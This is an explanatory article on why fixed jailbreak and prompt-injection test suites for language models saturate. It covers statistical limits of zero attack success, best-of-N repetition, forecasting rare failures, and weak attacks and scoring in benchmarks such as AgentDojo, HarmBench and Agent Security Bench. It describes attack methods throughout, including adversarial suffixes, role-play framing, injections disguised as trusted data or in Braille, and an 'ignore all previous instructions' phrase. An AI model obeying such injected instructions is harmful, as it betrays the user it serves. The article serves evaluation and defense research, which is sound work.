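# When fixed adversarial test suites saturate and stop measuring robustness

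## What is a fixed adversarial test suite, and when is it saturated?

A fixed adversarial test suite is a stored set of attack inputs that developers run against an AI system to find out how many get through. Its creators chose the inputs before the system under test existed, or without regard to it, and testers reuse them unchanged on each system. These systems are mostly large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to answer questions, write code and, when given tools such as an email account, act on a user's behalf. Each stored input is a *probe*. Anything a developer adds to stop attacks, such as safety training, a message filter, a special prompt or a restriction on tools, is a *defense* or *mitigation*.

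A fixed suite gives every system the same probes, so scores are comparable and a developer can quickly see whether a new model has got worse. But scores are now so close to the limit that they leave little room to show improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for that model's release, described the company's standard set of forbidden requests as "relatively saturated" and no longer useful for tracking small changes. Any system that blocks every probe has an attack score of zero, so the suite can't distinguish it from a slightly better system, or possibly from one that a determined attacker could still break.

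### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A *jailbreak* is a user input that gets a model to give help it should refuse. Suppose a school's tutoring chatbot must never give students finished homework. A student asks it for a short play in which a teacher reads the homework answers aloud, and the chatbot writes the play.

In a *prompt injection*, someone other than the user hides instructions in material that the model reads. For example, a user asks an assistant how many appointments there are on 15 May. One calendar entry, written by an outsider, contains a line telling the assistant to email a greeting to a stranger, and the assistant sends it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish injections, which defeat the user's intent, from jailbreaks, which defeat the model designer's. Jailbreaks usually concern content that could harm the public, while injections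 usually harm a particular user, for instance by leaking private data or deleting files.

### Making and running a suite

Building a fixed adversarial test suite starts with a list of harmful goals. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) calls them seed goals, meaning requests for something a model should refuse, written without any trick to make it comply. In a prompt-injection suite, the goal is an action, such as moving money to the attacker's account.

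Next the builder collects attacks, usually ones that worked on some earlier model. For example, a role-play framing that worked on a chatbot two years ago becomes a template, and inserting a hundred goals into it makes a hundred probes. OpenAI built its jailbreak test for GPT-5 this way, by inserting known jailbreaks into requests from its own refusal tests. Some templates work on far more requests than others. A *universal jailbreak* is a reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, though each source sets its own threshold for "most".

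The tester then sends every probe to the target and records the response. The target may include more than the model, because a commercial model often sits behind a separate filter. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark of 14 models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores because moderation software blocked every attack prompt before it reached the model. Those scores measure the filter, since the models produced no answers to judge.

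Last comes the *judge*: the person, program or model that decides whether each attack succeeded. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attempts that the judge marks as successes. Zhang and colleagues treat a suite as a set of pairs, each a goal $g$ with an attack prompt $p$. For a model $M$, the judge $J$ gives 1 if the response $M(p)$ achieves the goal and 0 if it does not. For a suite of $n$ pairs, the ASR is the sum of these marks divided by $n$:

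$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{J(g_1, M(p_1)) + \cdots + J(g_n, M(p_n))}{n}.$$

Three successes in 200 probes make an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.5%. Some developers instead publish the percentage of attacks that fail. In OpenAI's jailbreak test, 99.5% to 99.9% of responses from the reasoning version of GPT-5 were not marked unsafe by the judge, depending on the category. That is an ASR of 0.1% to 0.5%. Its predecessor, o3, had already reached 98.5% to 99.5% on the same measure.

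### AdvBench, HarmBench and AgentDojo

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, July 2023) introduced AdvBench to test the paper's automatic jailbreak method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG searches for a string of characters that, when appended to a user's request, makes a model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. AdvBench contains 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful instructions. An attack on a harmful string succeeds only if the model outputs that exact string. For an instruction, any reasonable attempt to comply counts as a success, and deciding whether the model made one can require human judgment.

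In February 2024, *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced 510 harmful behaviors based on the usage policies of four AI companies. Of these, 110 come with an image. The paper sets aside 100 behaviors for development and 410 for testing, and forbids tuning an attack or a defense on the test portion. A language model trained for the task judges most behaviors. It counts a model's clear attempt at a harmful behavior as a successful attack even if, for example, the resulting code has errors, so that a model does not look safe because it is incompetent. For copyrighted text, a program checks whether the protected passage appears. The researchers also fixed the length of responses because they found that this setting alone could change the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30% under older scoring methods.

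*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, June 2024) tests prompt injection in four simulated environments: an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 ordinary user tasks, and pairing each task with each attacker goal in the same environment gives 629 security cases. Ordinary code scores each run by checking the environment afterward, for example to see whether an email was sent or money was transferred. The suite avoids using a language model as judge because an injection strong enough to hijack the assistant might hijack the judge too. Alongside attack success rate (ASR), *AgentDojo* reports *utility*, which is how well the system does its legitimate work with and without an attack; without this measure, an assistant that refused everything would look ideal.

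The number of test cases has since grown. *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a US government fork of the code, added attacker goals about mass data theft to the workspace environment, and the original project adopted them. Inspect Evals' reimplementation, *AgentDojo*, lists 14 workspace goals, up from 6 in the first version. Each goal is paired with each of the environment's 40 user tasks, so the 8 extra goals add 320 cases and raise the total from 629 to 949. That is consistent with the "over 900" combinations in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). The greeting email in the example above closely follows one of the listed goals.

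All three collections store goals, and an attack method supplies the wording. Debenedetti and colleagues said they did not intend AgentDojo to be a static benchmark and expected others to add new attacks. Such a collection becomes a fixed suite when testers keep running the attack text that came with it. The Inspect Evals version of AgentDojo includes only one attack, and according to its documentation, US and UK government institutes have developed better ones that are not public.

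### When a suite is saturated

A suite is *saturated* when the tested systems score so close to the limit that their scores no longer distinguish them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) require both that the top systems' scores are statistically alike and that they are near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated. For example, if five models all score about 40%, scores may spread out again when a better generation arrives.

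To measure how tightly the leaders have bunched, they compare the gap between the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best $s_5$ with the noise in that gap:

$$S = \exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}_\Delta}\right)^{2}\right].$$

Here $\mathrm{SE}_\Delta$ is the standard error of the difference. The default calculation treats a test of $n$ items as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$, so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. An index near 1 means that the gap can't be distinguished from noise.

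The same arithmetic works for attacks if the score is the share of probes blocked. If the best system blocks all 400 probes in a suite and the fifth-best blocks 398, the index is about 0.90, in the band that Akhtar and colleagues label very high. If the fifth-best blocks only 360, the index is about 0.11. Of the 60 language-model benchmarks they sampled, mostly tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more.

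Developers have responded by making their attack tests harder. When testing GPT-5.2 in December 2025, OpenAI removed the jailbreak examples on which all its models, including the much older GPT-4o, were consistently safe, because the full set was "highly saturated". In August 2026, OpenAI still cited saturation as its reason for having replaced its standard set of forbidden requests with more difficult conversations.

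### Why "every system scores near zero" does not mean "no attack works"

A saturated test suite doesn't show that no attack works, because its scores cover only the inputs on a list, not every input that someone could write. Zou and colleagues' results show how much a model's score on a list can differ from its robustness to other inputs. They sent 388 harmful instructions to five commercial models, first as plain requests and then with GCG suffixes optimized on other, openly available models. For the suffix attacks, an instruction counts as broken if at least one suffix worked.

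| Model | ASR, plain request | ASR, best of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 66.0% |

Claude 1, Claude 2 and PaLM-2 all score zero on the plain requests, but when the suffixes are added, their highest and lowest scores are more than sixty percentage points apart.

The gap persists in newer models. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful tasks from AILuminate, an established safety benchmark, in literary and other humanities styles without changing their objectives. Across 31 frontier models, the original prompts had an ASR of 3.84%, while the rewritten versions had ASRs from 36.8% to 65.0%, depending on the style.

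The reason lies in what each kind of test needs to estimate. Someone who gives a model 500 algebra problems wants to know how it will do on algebra problems in general, and an average answers that well enough, since the next problem does not go looking for the model's weak spots. If the test is a valid one, saturation may even be good news: Akhtar and colleagues allow that it can mean that models have mastered the task. An attacker, by contrast, chooses the next input because it seems likely to succeed, and can discard a thousand failures. Robustness therefore depends on the best attack available. If $A$ is the set of all inputs open to the attacker, the quantity of interest for a goal $g$ is

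$$\max_{p\in A} J(g, M(p)),$$

whereas the suite's ASR is an average over the few members of $A$ that somebody happened to write down. A zero average means that each stored probe failed. It puts no limit on the rest of $A$.

How serious this is depends on the size of $A$. In much of the older research on image classifiers, the attacker could change each pixel only slightly, commonly by at most 8/255 of its range, and automated search was good at finding the worst case within that limit. Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that researchers almost always leave the attack space unbounded for language models, since any text might work, and that automated search is much less effective there.

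Some tests go beyond average attack success and partly approximate the maximum. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes run several attacks on each case and count the case as broken if any one succeeds. Results from the first HarmBench comparison suggest this is worth doing. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and found that every method had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model did poorly against at least one method. A "best of" score still covers only the attacks on the list, and the field mostly has lists of known problems. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only known, predefined risks. They recommend calling the results observed frequencies rather than probabilities, because a benchmark measures resistance to specific prompts.

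### Static attacks, adaptive attacks and threat models

A *static attack* does not change in response to the defense, while an *adaptive attack* is designed or optimized against the particular defense under test. Every probe in a fixed suite is static, even if it was originally an adaptive attack on an earlier model. Running an off-the-shelf search algorithm such as GCG without adjusting it to the defense falls between the two, and Nasr and colleagues consider that insufficient too. Their adaptive attacks got past all 12 published defenses they tested, most with an ASR above 90%, although the original evaluations had reported rates near zero for most of these defenses.

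Which attack is "the best available" depends on the attacker. A *threat model* states what the attacker wants, knows and can access, and what resources they have. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access: an attacker may have the model's full internals, may be able to submit inputs and see the model's numerical scores for possible outputs, or may see only the final text. An example of knowledge is the user's name, which an attacker must know to write an injection that greets the user by name. The *attack budget* is the limit on attempts, computation, money or expert time. Nasr and colleagues grant the attacker ample computation because they want to know whether a defense works at all, not how many resources it takes to break. A developer who worries mainly about casual misuse could justify assuming a smaller budget, but has to state it, because the same system may be robust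 under one threat model and easy to break under another.

### What a zero can mean

The defense may be robust, in which case the probes fail for a reason that also applies to attacks nobody has tried. For example, an email assistant that cannot make payments will not pay an attacker, however the injection is worded.

The suite may be weak, either because its attacks would fail against almost any model or because its judge misses successful attacks. Zou and colleagues ran an older automated attack called GBDA on individual AdvBench instructions, and it never succeeded against Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. GCG succeeded against the same model on 56% of them. A suite built from GBDA's output would have recorded no successful attacks on that model.

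Or the defense may be *overfitting to probes*, which means that it blocks the known attacks but not new ones with the same goal. A filter that has learned the stock phrases of published jailbreaks behaves this way. This zero is easier to mistake for robustness than one from a weak suite, because the probes do break an undefended model and the defense does stop them. Detecting overfitting requires attacks that the defense's builders had no chance to learn from, such as a *held-out attack family*, a type of attack that they used only for testing and not for building or tuning the defense. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says that the company reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to make sure that they still failed, then started new rounds of automated red-teaming, in which programs search for new jailbreaks.

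## What does zero attack success tell you statistically?

A system can block every probe in a suite and still be vulnerable to attacks of the same kind, because the suite may not have included the ones that would have worked. A statistical upper limit on how often such attacks could succeed is easy to calculate, but it depends on assumptions that attack suites mostly don't meet.

### The rule of three

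Suppose that every attempt succeeds with the same probability $p$, whatever happens in the other attempts. All $n$ attempts then fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks as $p$ grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a run of $n$ failures would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

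$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, a tester who sees zero successes in 300 attempts can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1%.

Medical researchers use the same calculation when a small trial finds no side effects. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, give the exact limit, $1-\alpha^{1/n}$ for a confidence level of $1-\alpha$, which also works when $n$ is small. In their example, up to 31% of patients who start a certain cancer drug permanently lose some hearing. If seven patients take the drug with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from so little data that a treatment is harmless.

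*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports zero attack success on AgentDojo, which has 949 cases in its current version. The defense places two filters between a GPT-4o agent and its tools. One removes unnecessary private data from what the agent sends, and the other removes suspicious instructions from what the tools return. The attack success rate (ASR) was 57.69% with no defense and 0.00% with both filters. If the 949 cases were independent trials, then by the rule of three, one pass with no successful attacks would still be compatible with a true ASR of up to $3/949$, or about 0.32%.

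Few safety evaluations publish such a bound. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the safety benchmarks they reviewed rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail proportions, typically without confidence intervals. *NetInjectBench* (2026), which tests prompt injection against agents that manage computer networks, is an exception. Its best defense allowed no unsafe actions in 240 attack scenarios, and the paper reports an upper limit of 1.58%. This is higher than the 1.25% given by the rule of three because the paper uses a two-sided interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error above the limit instead of 5%.

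### How many independent trials are there in 949 cases?

The 0.32% bound is too generous to the defense, because AgentDojo's cases are combinations of only 97 user tasks and 35 attacker goals, and testers often run all of them with a single attack template. The bound depends heavily on which of these counts as a trial:

| What counts as one trial | Number of trials | 95% upper bound after zero successes |
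|---|---|---|
| Test case | 949 | 0.32% |
| User task | 97 | 3.0% |
| Attacker goal | 35 | 8.2% |
| Attack template | 1 | 95% |

Which row is closest to the truth depends on why the attacks fail. For example, if a model refuses to send security codes to strangers, it will probably refuse in all 40 workspace tasks, so those 40 failures are more like one observation than 40. Attack success seems to depend strongly on the attacker's goal. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, reports an average ASR of 57% across five attacker goals in tests on AgentDojo, with some goals well above the average and others far below it.

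Survey statisticians have a standard correction for observations that come in groups. If each group has $m$ cases and the outcomes of two cases in the same group have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ cases are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. AgentDojo has about 27 cases per attacker goal. With a correlation of 0.1, the 949 cases are worth about 260 and the bound rises to 1.1%. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth fewer than 70 and the bound is 4.4%. Unfortunately, a tester can't estimate the correlation from a run in which every attack failed, since all the outcomes are identical. Results from the undefended system would give a rough idea, though a defense may change the pattern.

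The last row of the table is the most troubling. Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran AgentDojo with only its "important instructions" attack, which tells the agent to carry out the attacker's task before the user's. *SecPO*, an October 2026 paper on training models to resist prompt injection, still used only that attack for its static test. If a defense works by recognizing that wording, it blocks all 949 cases for the same reason, so they amount to one trial. The exact formula then gives a bound of 95%, and the tester has learned almost nothing about other wordings or attack types in general.

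CAISI's experiments suggest how much the wording can matter. Its staff worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks against an agent running the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a random subset of the workspace tasks and testing on the rest. The strongest existing attack had an ASR of 11%, and the strongest new one had 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments without further development. Testing the existing attack on more tasks of the same kind would have made the 11% estimate more precise, but would not have moved it toward 81%.

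Testers can learn more from a similar number of runs by trying several templates on each case. *Render Before Reading* (2026) took 130 pairs of tasks and goals from AgentDojo and tried seven templates on each, for 910 runs per model and input channel. A pair counts as broken if at least one template works. With only 130 pairs, a zero on this test would give a bound of about 2.3%, looser than a zero on the full suite would give, but it would be evidence about seven wordings instead of one. *SecPO*'s separate test with adaptive attacks covers just 80 pairs, so the bound after a zero would be almost 4%, but that zero would still be better evidence of robustness than a clean pass through 949 cases with one template. The bound is therefore a poor guide to the strength of a test unless the attacks are comparable.

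### Attacks that an opponent chooses

A suite with thousands of independently written templates would solve the problem of small numbers, but its bound would still apply only to attacks drawn the same way as the suite's. If one phrasing in a million gets past a filter, a tester who tries 949 random phrasings will almost certainly see them all fail and conclude, correctly, that fewer than 0.32% of such phrasings work. But an attacker who finds a phrasing that works, whether by search, luck or reading about it on a forum, can use it every time.

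Bhagwatkar and colleagues showed this on their own defense. They got an injection past the filter on tool outputs by disguising it, for instance in Braille. Their 0.00% attack success rate is still correct for the attack they had run, but no calculation based on those runs could have predicted the Braille result, because the suite contained nothing like it.

Yu and colleagues recommend treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in deployment and adding a safety margin, as engineers do. This is sensible for a system that fails 5% of the time. But when the failure rate is zero, the lower bound is also zero, which adds no information because risk can't be negative. The estimate then consists entirely of the safety margin, and the test results give no basis for choosing its size.

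### Repeated attempts

Attackers who can't improve an attack can still repeat it. If each attempt has an independent probability $p$ of success, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.3\%$, which is just inside the AgentDojo bound, an attacker has about a 26% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and about a 95% chance in 1,000.

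The 95% figure appears again because the bound after $n$ failures is the value of $p$ for which $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. At that value, an attacker who makes $n$ attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. So $n$ failed attempts can't rule out, at the usual level of confidence, that an attacker with the same number of attempts would very likely break the system. To show that 1,000 attempts have at most a 1% chance of success, a tester would need to show that $p$ is below about 0.001%, which takes roughly 300,000 independent failures by the rule of three.

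The formula holds only if the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Sending the same text 1,000 times to a system that always gives the same answer amounts to one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) argues that a success rate over many tries is meaningful only if the tries differ, either because the attack varies its wording at random or because the target's behavior varies. As a check, it recommends counting the distinct responses to each request and dividing by the number of tries. A value near 1 means almost all the responses were different.

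Unequal difficulty changes the result even more. Suppose that 3% of the requests in a suite have a 10% chance of working on each attempt and the others never work. The average success rate per attempt is still 0.3%, but making 100 or even 1,000 attempts at every request now breaks only about 3% of them. An attacker who wants the answer to one particular request will usually fail, but one who would accept any harmful answer can look for the easy requests, where 22 attempts at a single request have about a 90% chance of producing at least one success.

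Real results fall between these extremes. When CAISI repeated each attack on its five AgentDojo goals 25 times, the average ASR rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, the probability of 25 failures in a row would have been less than one in a billion, and the ASR would have been almost 100%. Some of the attacks must therefore have had a much lower chance than the average. To predict the effect of repetition, a tester needs to know both the average, such as 57% or 0.3%, and how the chances vary from request to request.

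### Best-of-N jailbreaking

The best-known evidence on repeated attempts at scale comes from Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They randomly altered 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, for example by shuffling letters or changing capitals, and sent up to 10,000 versions of each, stopping when one worked. The method doesn't use earlier failures to choose later attempts, so it fits the repeated-attempt formula more closely than most attacks do. With so many attempts, even a rare mistake by the automated judge would produce false successes, so the researchers reviewed every flagged response by hand.

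Gemini 1.5 Pro, with its optional safety filter switched off, gave no harmful responses to 159 requests sent once each in their plain form. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an attack success rate of 0.6%. After 10,000 altered versions of each request, the rates were 50% for Gemini and 78% for Claude. Both models are now old, but the same arithmetic applies to newer ones. By the rule of three, Gemini's zero on 159 requests was compatible with a success rate of up to 1.9% per attempt. Even a request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of working per attempt has a 63% chance of working at least once in 10,000 attempts.

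With 500 attempts per request, randomly altered versions broke 24% of the requests on Gemini 1.5 Pro, about 3.5 times the share that 500 plain repetitions broke. Success also depended heavily on chance. When the researchers sent altered prompts that had already worked again, they got a harmful response only about 20% of the time. A probe in a fixed suite that fails on its single run may therefore well work on another.

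Hughes and colleagues also found that the results followed a fairly regular curve. If $\mathrm{ASR}_N$ is the share of requests broken within $N$ attempts, then approximately

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR}_N) = aN^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model. This is a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. They fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the final ASR, at 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The average error was 4.6 percentage points. For the models that turned out to be easiest to break, however, the predictions were consistently too low.

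### Predicting many attempts from a few

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, explain the curve by the variation in difficulty between requests. Each request has its own success probability, and they assume that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large $N$, this leads to

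$$\mathrm{ASR}_N \approx 1 - C N^{-\alpha},$$

where the shape of the distribution determines both $C$ and $\alpha$. The unbroken share of requests shrinks as a power of $N$. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, for example, a hundred times as many attempts cut that share by a factor of ten.

The new method was tested with three attack methods, two target models and two judges on the same 159 requests, using 100 attempts per request to predict the attack success rate (ASR) after 1,000. Its average error was 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each request's success rate over the 100 attempts into the repeated-attempt formula, had an average error of 12.04 points and nearly always predicted too low a rate. When GPT-4.1-mini was attacked with random text changes, the true ASR under one judge was 92.6%. The simpler method predicted 77.2% and the new one 89.4%. The simpler method underestimates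 because it treats a request that failed 100 times as one that will never work, which is the same mistake as reading a zero ASR as proof of safety.

The number of attempts can also change which attack looks more dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes were less successful on the first attempt than a trained model that writes adversarial suffixes, but more successful by the fifteenth. A suite that runs each probe once would therefore rank the two attacks in the wrong order for an attacker who can make fifteen attempts.

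The exact curve is disputed. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, ran 10,000 attempts on several hundred AdvBench prompts and found that the exponent drifts as the number of attempts grows, so the power law is only approximate. In Biroli's model, the unbroken share eventually falls faster than any fixed power law. If the model is right, a power law fitted to a small test would underestimate the ASR for a very persistent attacker, which fits the errors Hughes and colleagues saw on the weaker models. Biroli used the five-parameter model to extrapolate from 100 attempts to 10,000. However, the experiments used open models of at most 9 billion parameters and mostly added random noise to the model's internal representation of the text, which an outside attacker can't do. Biroli also set the noise so that typically 1% to 5% of attempts would succeed.

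Fitting any of these curves requires some successes, which a saturated suite may not provide. If every attempt on every request fails, the best-fitting Beta distribution has all its weight at zero, so the predicted ASR is zero for any number of attempts.

### Forecasting from a test to a deployment

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, avoid this problem by measuring how close each failed query came to working. A query's *elicitation probability* is the probability that the model's response to it shows the unwanted behavior. It may be one in a million, but it is seldom exactly zero, so it distinguishes queries that a pass/fail score would treat as equal. If a developer will receive $n$ queries with elicitation probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$ and answer each once, the chance of at least one bad response is

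$$1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n),$$

which is the repeated-attempt formula with a different probability for each attempt. Often a few queries with the highest probabilities account for most of the risk, so the task is to predict how high the highest ones will be.

The method first converts each probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above a level $t$ is close to a straight line when $t$ is high:

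$$\log \Pr(\psi > t) \approx at + b.$$

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.01% and the worst in 1,000 has 0.1%. This tenfold increase in queries multiplies $-\log p$ by 0.75. If the line continues, the worst query in 100,000 will have a probability of about 2%, although no query in the test came near that.

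For the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast for 90,000. Forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the rule of three applied to 900 failures only limits the average probability and can't forecast the probability for the worst query.

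Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a developer can calculate directly from the model's output probabilities. Measuring whether a model gives harmful instructions in any wording requires sampling many responses to each query. Jones and colleagues did this on a smaller scale with Claude 3.5 Haiku, using at least 100 responses per query. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) looks for ways to reduce the sampling needed by using a first, shallow test to decide which prompts to run more times.

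The greater difficulty is that the test queries must come from the same distribution as deployment queries. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example in which one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably include none of these, while ten billion prompts in deployment would include about a hundred. If such prompts differ in kind from the rest, the scores of ordinary prompts are a poor guide to them, and the forecast will be too low. Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They propose training models so that their worst failures are easier to forecast, which reduced the squared error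 by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings.

Jones and colleagues limited their misuse forecasts to attackers who don't adapt. An adaptive attack may be unlike any of the test queries, and the ten highest test scores can't be used to predict how well it will work.

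## Can a suite read zero because its attacks or its scoring are weak?

A zero is evidence of robustness only if the attacks had a real chance of working and the scoring would have detected any success. Bhagwatkar and colleagues checked both conditions while testing the two filters that had reached zero on AgentDojo. They concluded that the attacks in popular prompt-injection suites are weak and that some of the scoring is wrong.

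### Two filters and four benchmarks

Each filter is an ordinary language model with a short instruction. The input filter sees the user's task and a description of the tool, and trims the data going to the tool. The output filter also sees the user's task, and rewrites the tool's response instead of only flagging a suspected injection. The researchers didn't train either model for this job and used the same instructions on every benchmark.

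Besides AgentDojo, they tested three other benchmarks. Agent Security Bench has 400 cases in which an agent splits a task into two parts and picks tools for each. InjecAgent gives the agent prewritten tool responses containing injections that aim to harm the user directly or steal data. τ-bench measures how well agents handle long conversations with users. It has no attacks of its own, so the researchers added data theft. These are the results for GPT-4o with the output filter alone, where utility is the share of tasks completed when no attack is present:

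| Benchmark | ASR, no defense | ASR, output filter | Utility, no defense | Utility, output filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.69% | 0.00% | 83.02% | 74.09% |
| Agent Security Bench | 68.75% | 16.33% | 72.83% | 64.25% |
| InjecAgent, basic attacks | 8.30% | 0.30% | no measure | no measure |
| InjecAgent, enhanced attacks | 3.80% | 0.00% | no measure | no measure |
| τ-bench | 56.09% | 0.00% | 51.73% | 59.09% |

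The loss of utility on AgentDojo is somewhat uncertain. In a second comparison, Bhagwatkar and colleagues measured 67.68% utility and an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.02% for the same filter. Adding the input filter reduced the ASR to 0.00% but lowered utility to 58.41%, because the input filter sometimes removed data that the task needed. The input filter alone left an ASR of 18.15%.

### Attacks that are easy to recognize

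The attacks may be easy to spot, since many use fixed phrases or conspicuous formatting such as special tags. That is a simpler explanation than one short instruction having solved prompt injection, which would be surprising. When the researchers used GPT-4-turbo or Llama 3.3 70B as the filter instead, the attack success rate on AgentDojo stayed below 0.7%. They also argue that the models can't have memorized the attacks, because the models' training data ends before the benchmarks were released.

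InjecAgent's enhanced attacks were meant to be stronger than its basic ones, but they succeeded less than half as often against undefended GPT-4o. They put an emphatic order to ignore all previous instructions before the basic request, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues suspect that developers have trained recent models to ignore such openly malicious wording. A defense tested only on the enhanced attacks would start from an ASR of 3.8%, so reaching zero would be little evidence that it works.

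To test stronger attacks, the researchers ran a three-stage attack on AgentDojo's Slack environment, moving to the next stage only when the previous one failed. The first stage used one of AgentDojo's own attacks, which never got past the output filter. The second used seven templates that disguise the injection as trustworthy background information, sometimes beside an obviously malicious decoy, and it succeeded in 12.5% of cases. In the third, a language model that knew about the defense used feedback to rewrite failed injections up to ten times, which succeeded in another 17.5% of cases and brought the total to 30%.

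The same sequence succeeded in 75.5% of cases against PromptArmor, a rival defense that asks a language model to find injections and delete them. PromptArmor's published ASR on AgentDojo is 0.47%, so the two defenses were within half a percentage point of each other on the standard suite but 45 points apart under the stronger attacks. A saturated suite can therefore hide a large difference between defenses, although this comparison covers only one environment and may favor the output filter, since its developers designed the attacks.

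### Scoring that counts harmless behavior as an attack

Agent Security Bench has a scoring problem that makes agents look more vulnerable than they are. It adds the attacker's tools to the set available for each part of the task, even if the agent didn't choose them, and counts any use of one as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose from all the tools, including the attacker's, the attack success rate without a defense fell from 73.58% to 9.25%. Some of the attacker's tools also do harmless things, so the output filter has nothing to remove, which explains much of the 16.33% of attacks it failed to stop.

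An inflated starting ASR also makes a later drop to zero look more impressive. A defense that appears to lower the ASR from 73.58% to zero has lowered it by only 9.25 percentage points if the correct starting figure is 9.25%.

Some cases are harder to classify. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) found that the agent also refuses at some point in 5% to 28% of the attacks that Agent Security Bench records as successful. The refusal makes no difference to the victim if the tool has already sent the money, but it might matter for measuring whether the agent went along with the attacker. The paper therefore reports a second success rate that counts only attacks in which the agent never refuses.

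AgentDojo's bugs mainly affect utility. In one task, the injection replaces the items and amounts on a bill that the user wants to pay, so the agent can't complete the task even if it ignores the attacker. In another, the agent must send someone a summary, and the scoring program checks that the recipient has exactly one new message, so an agent fails if it sends the summary and then a second message. After Bhagwatkar and colleagues corrected such cases, undefended GPT-4o's utility under attack rose from 60.87% to 72.19%. Its ASR hardly changed, from 34.22% to 34.32% with the attack used in this test, so these bugs don't explain why defenses reach zero on AgentDojo, and weak attacks are the better explanation.

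Agent Security Bench measures utility by whether the agent called the expected tools, in any order. Llama 70B got a perfect score by calling every tool at every step. InjecAgent doesn't measure utility. Bhagwatkar and colleagues advise against using either suite's numbers in future and released a corrected AgentDojo. They recommend that new suites leave the choice of tools to the agent, keep the information needed for the task intact, and check whether the agent did what the user wanted.

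### Attacks that never reach the agent

An attack can also fail because the testing software never delivers it. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited a prompt-injection benchmark whose software inserted an injection only if a text field matched one of four exact phrases. Otherwise it ran the case without the injection and gave no warning. 39 of the 43 attacks therefore never reached the agent, but the software still counted them as trials.

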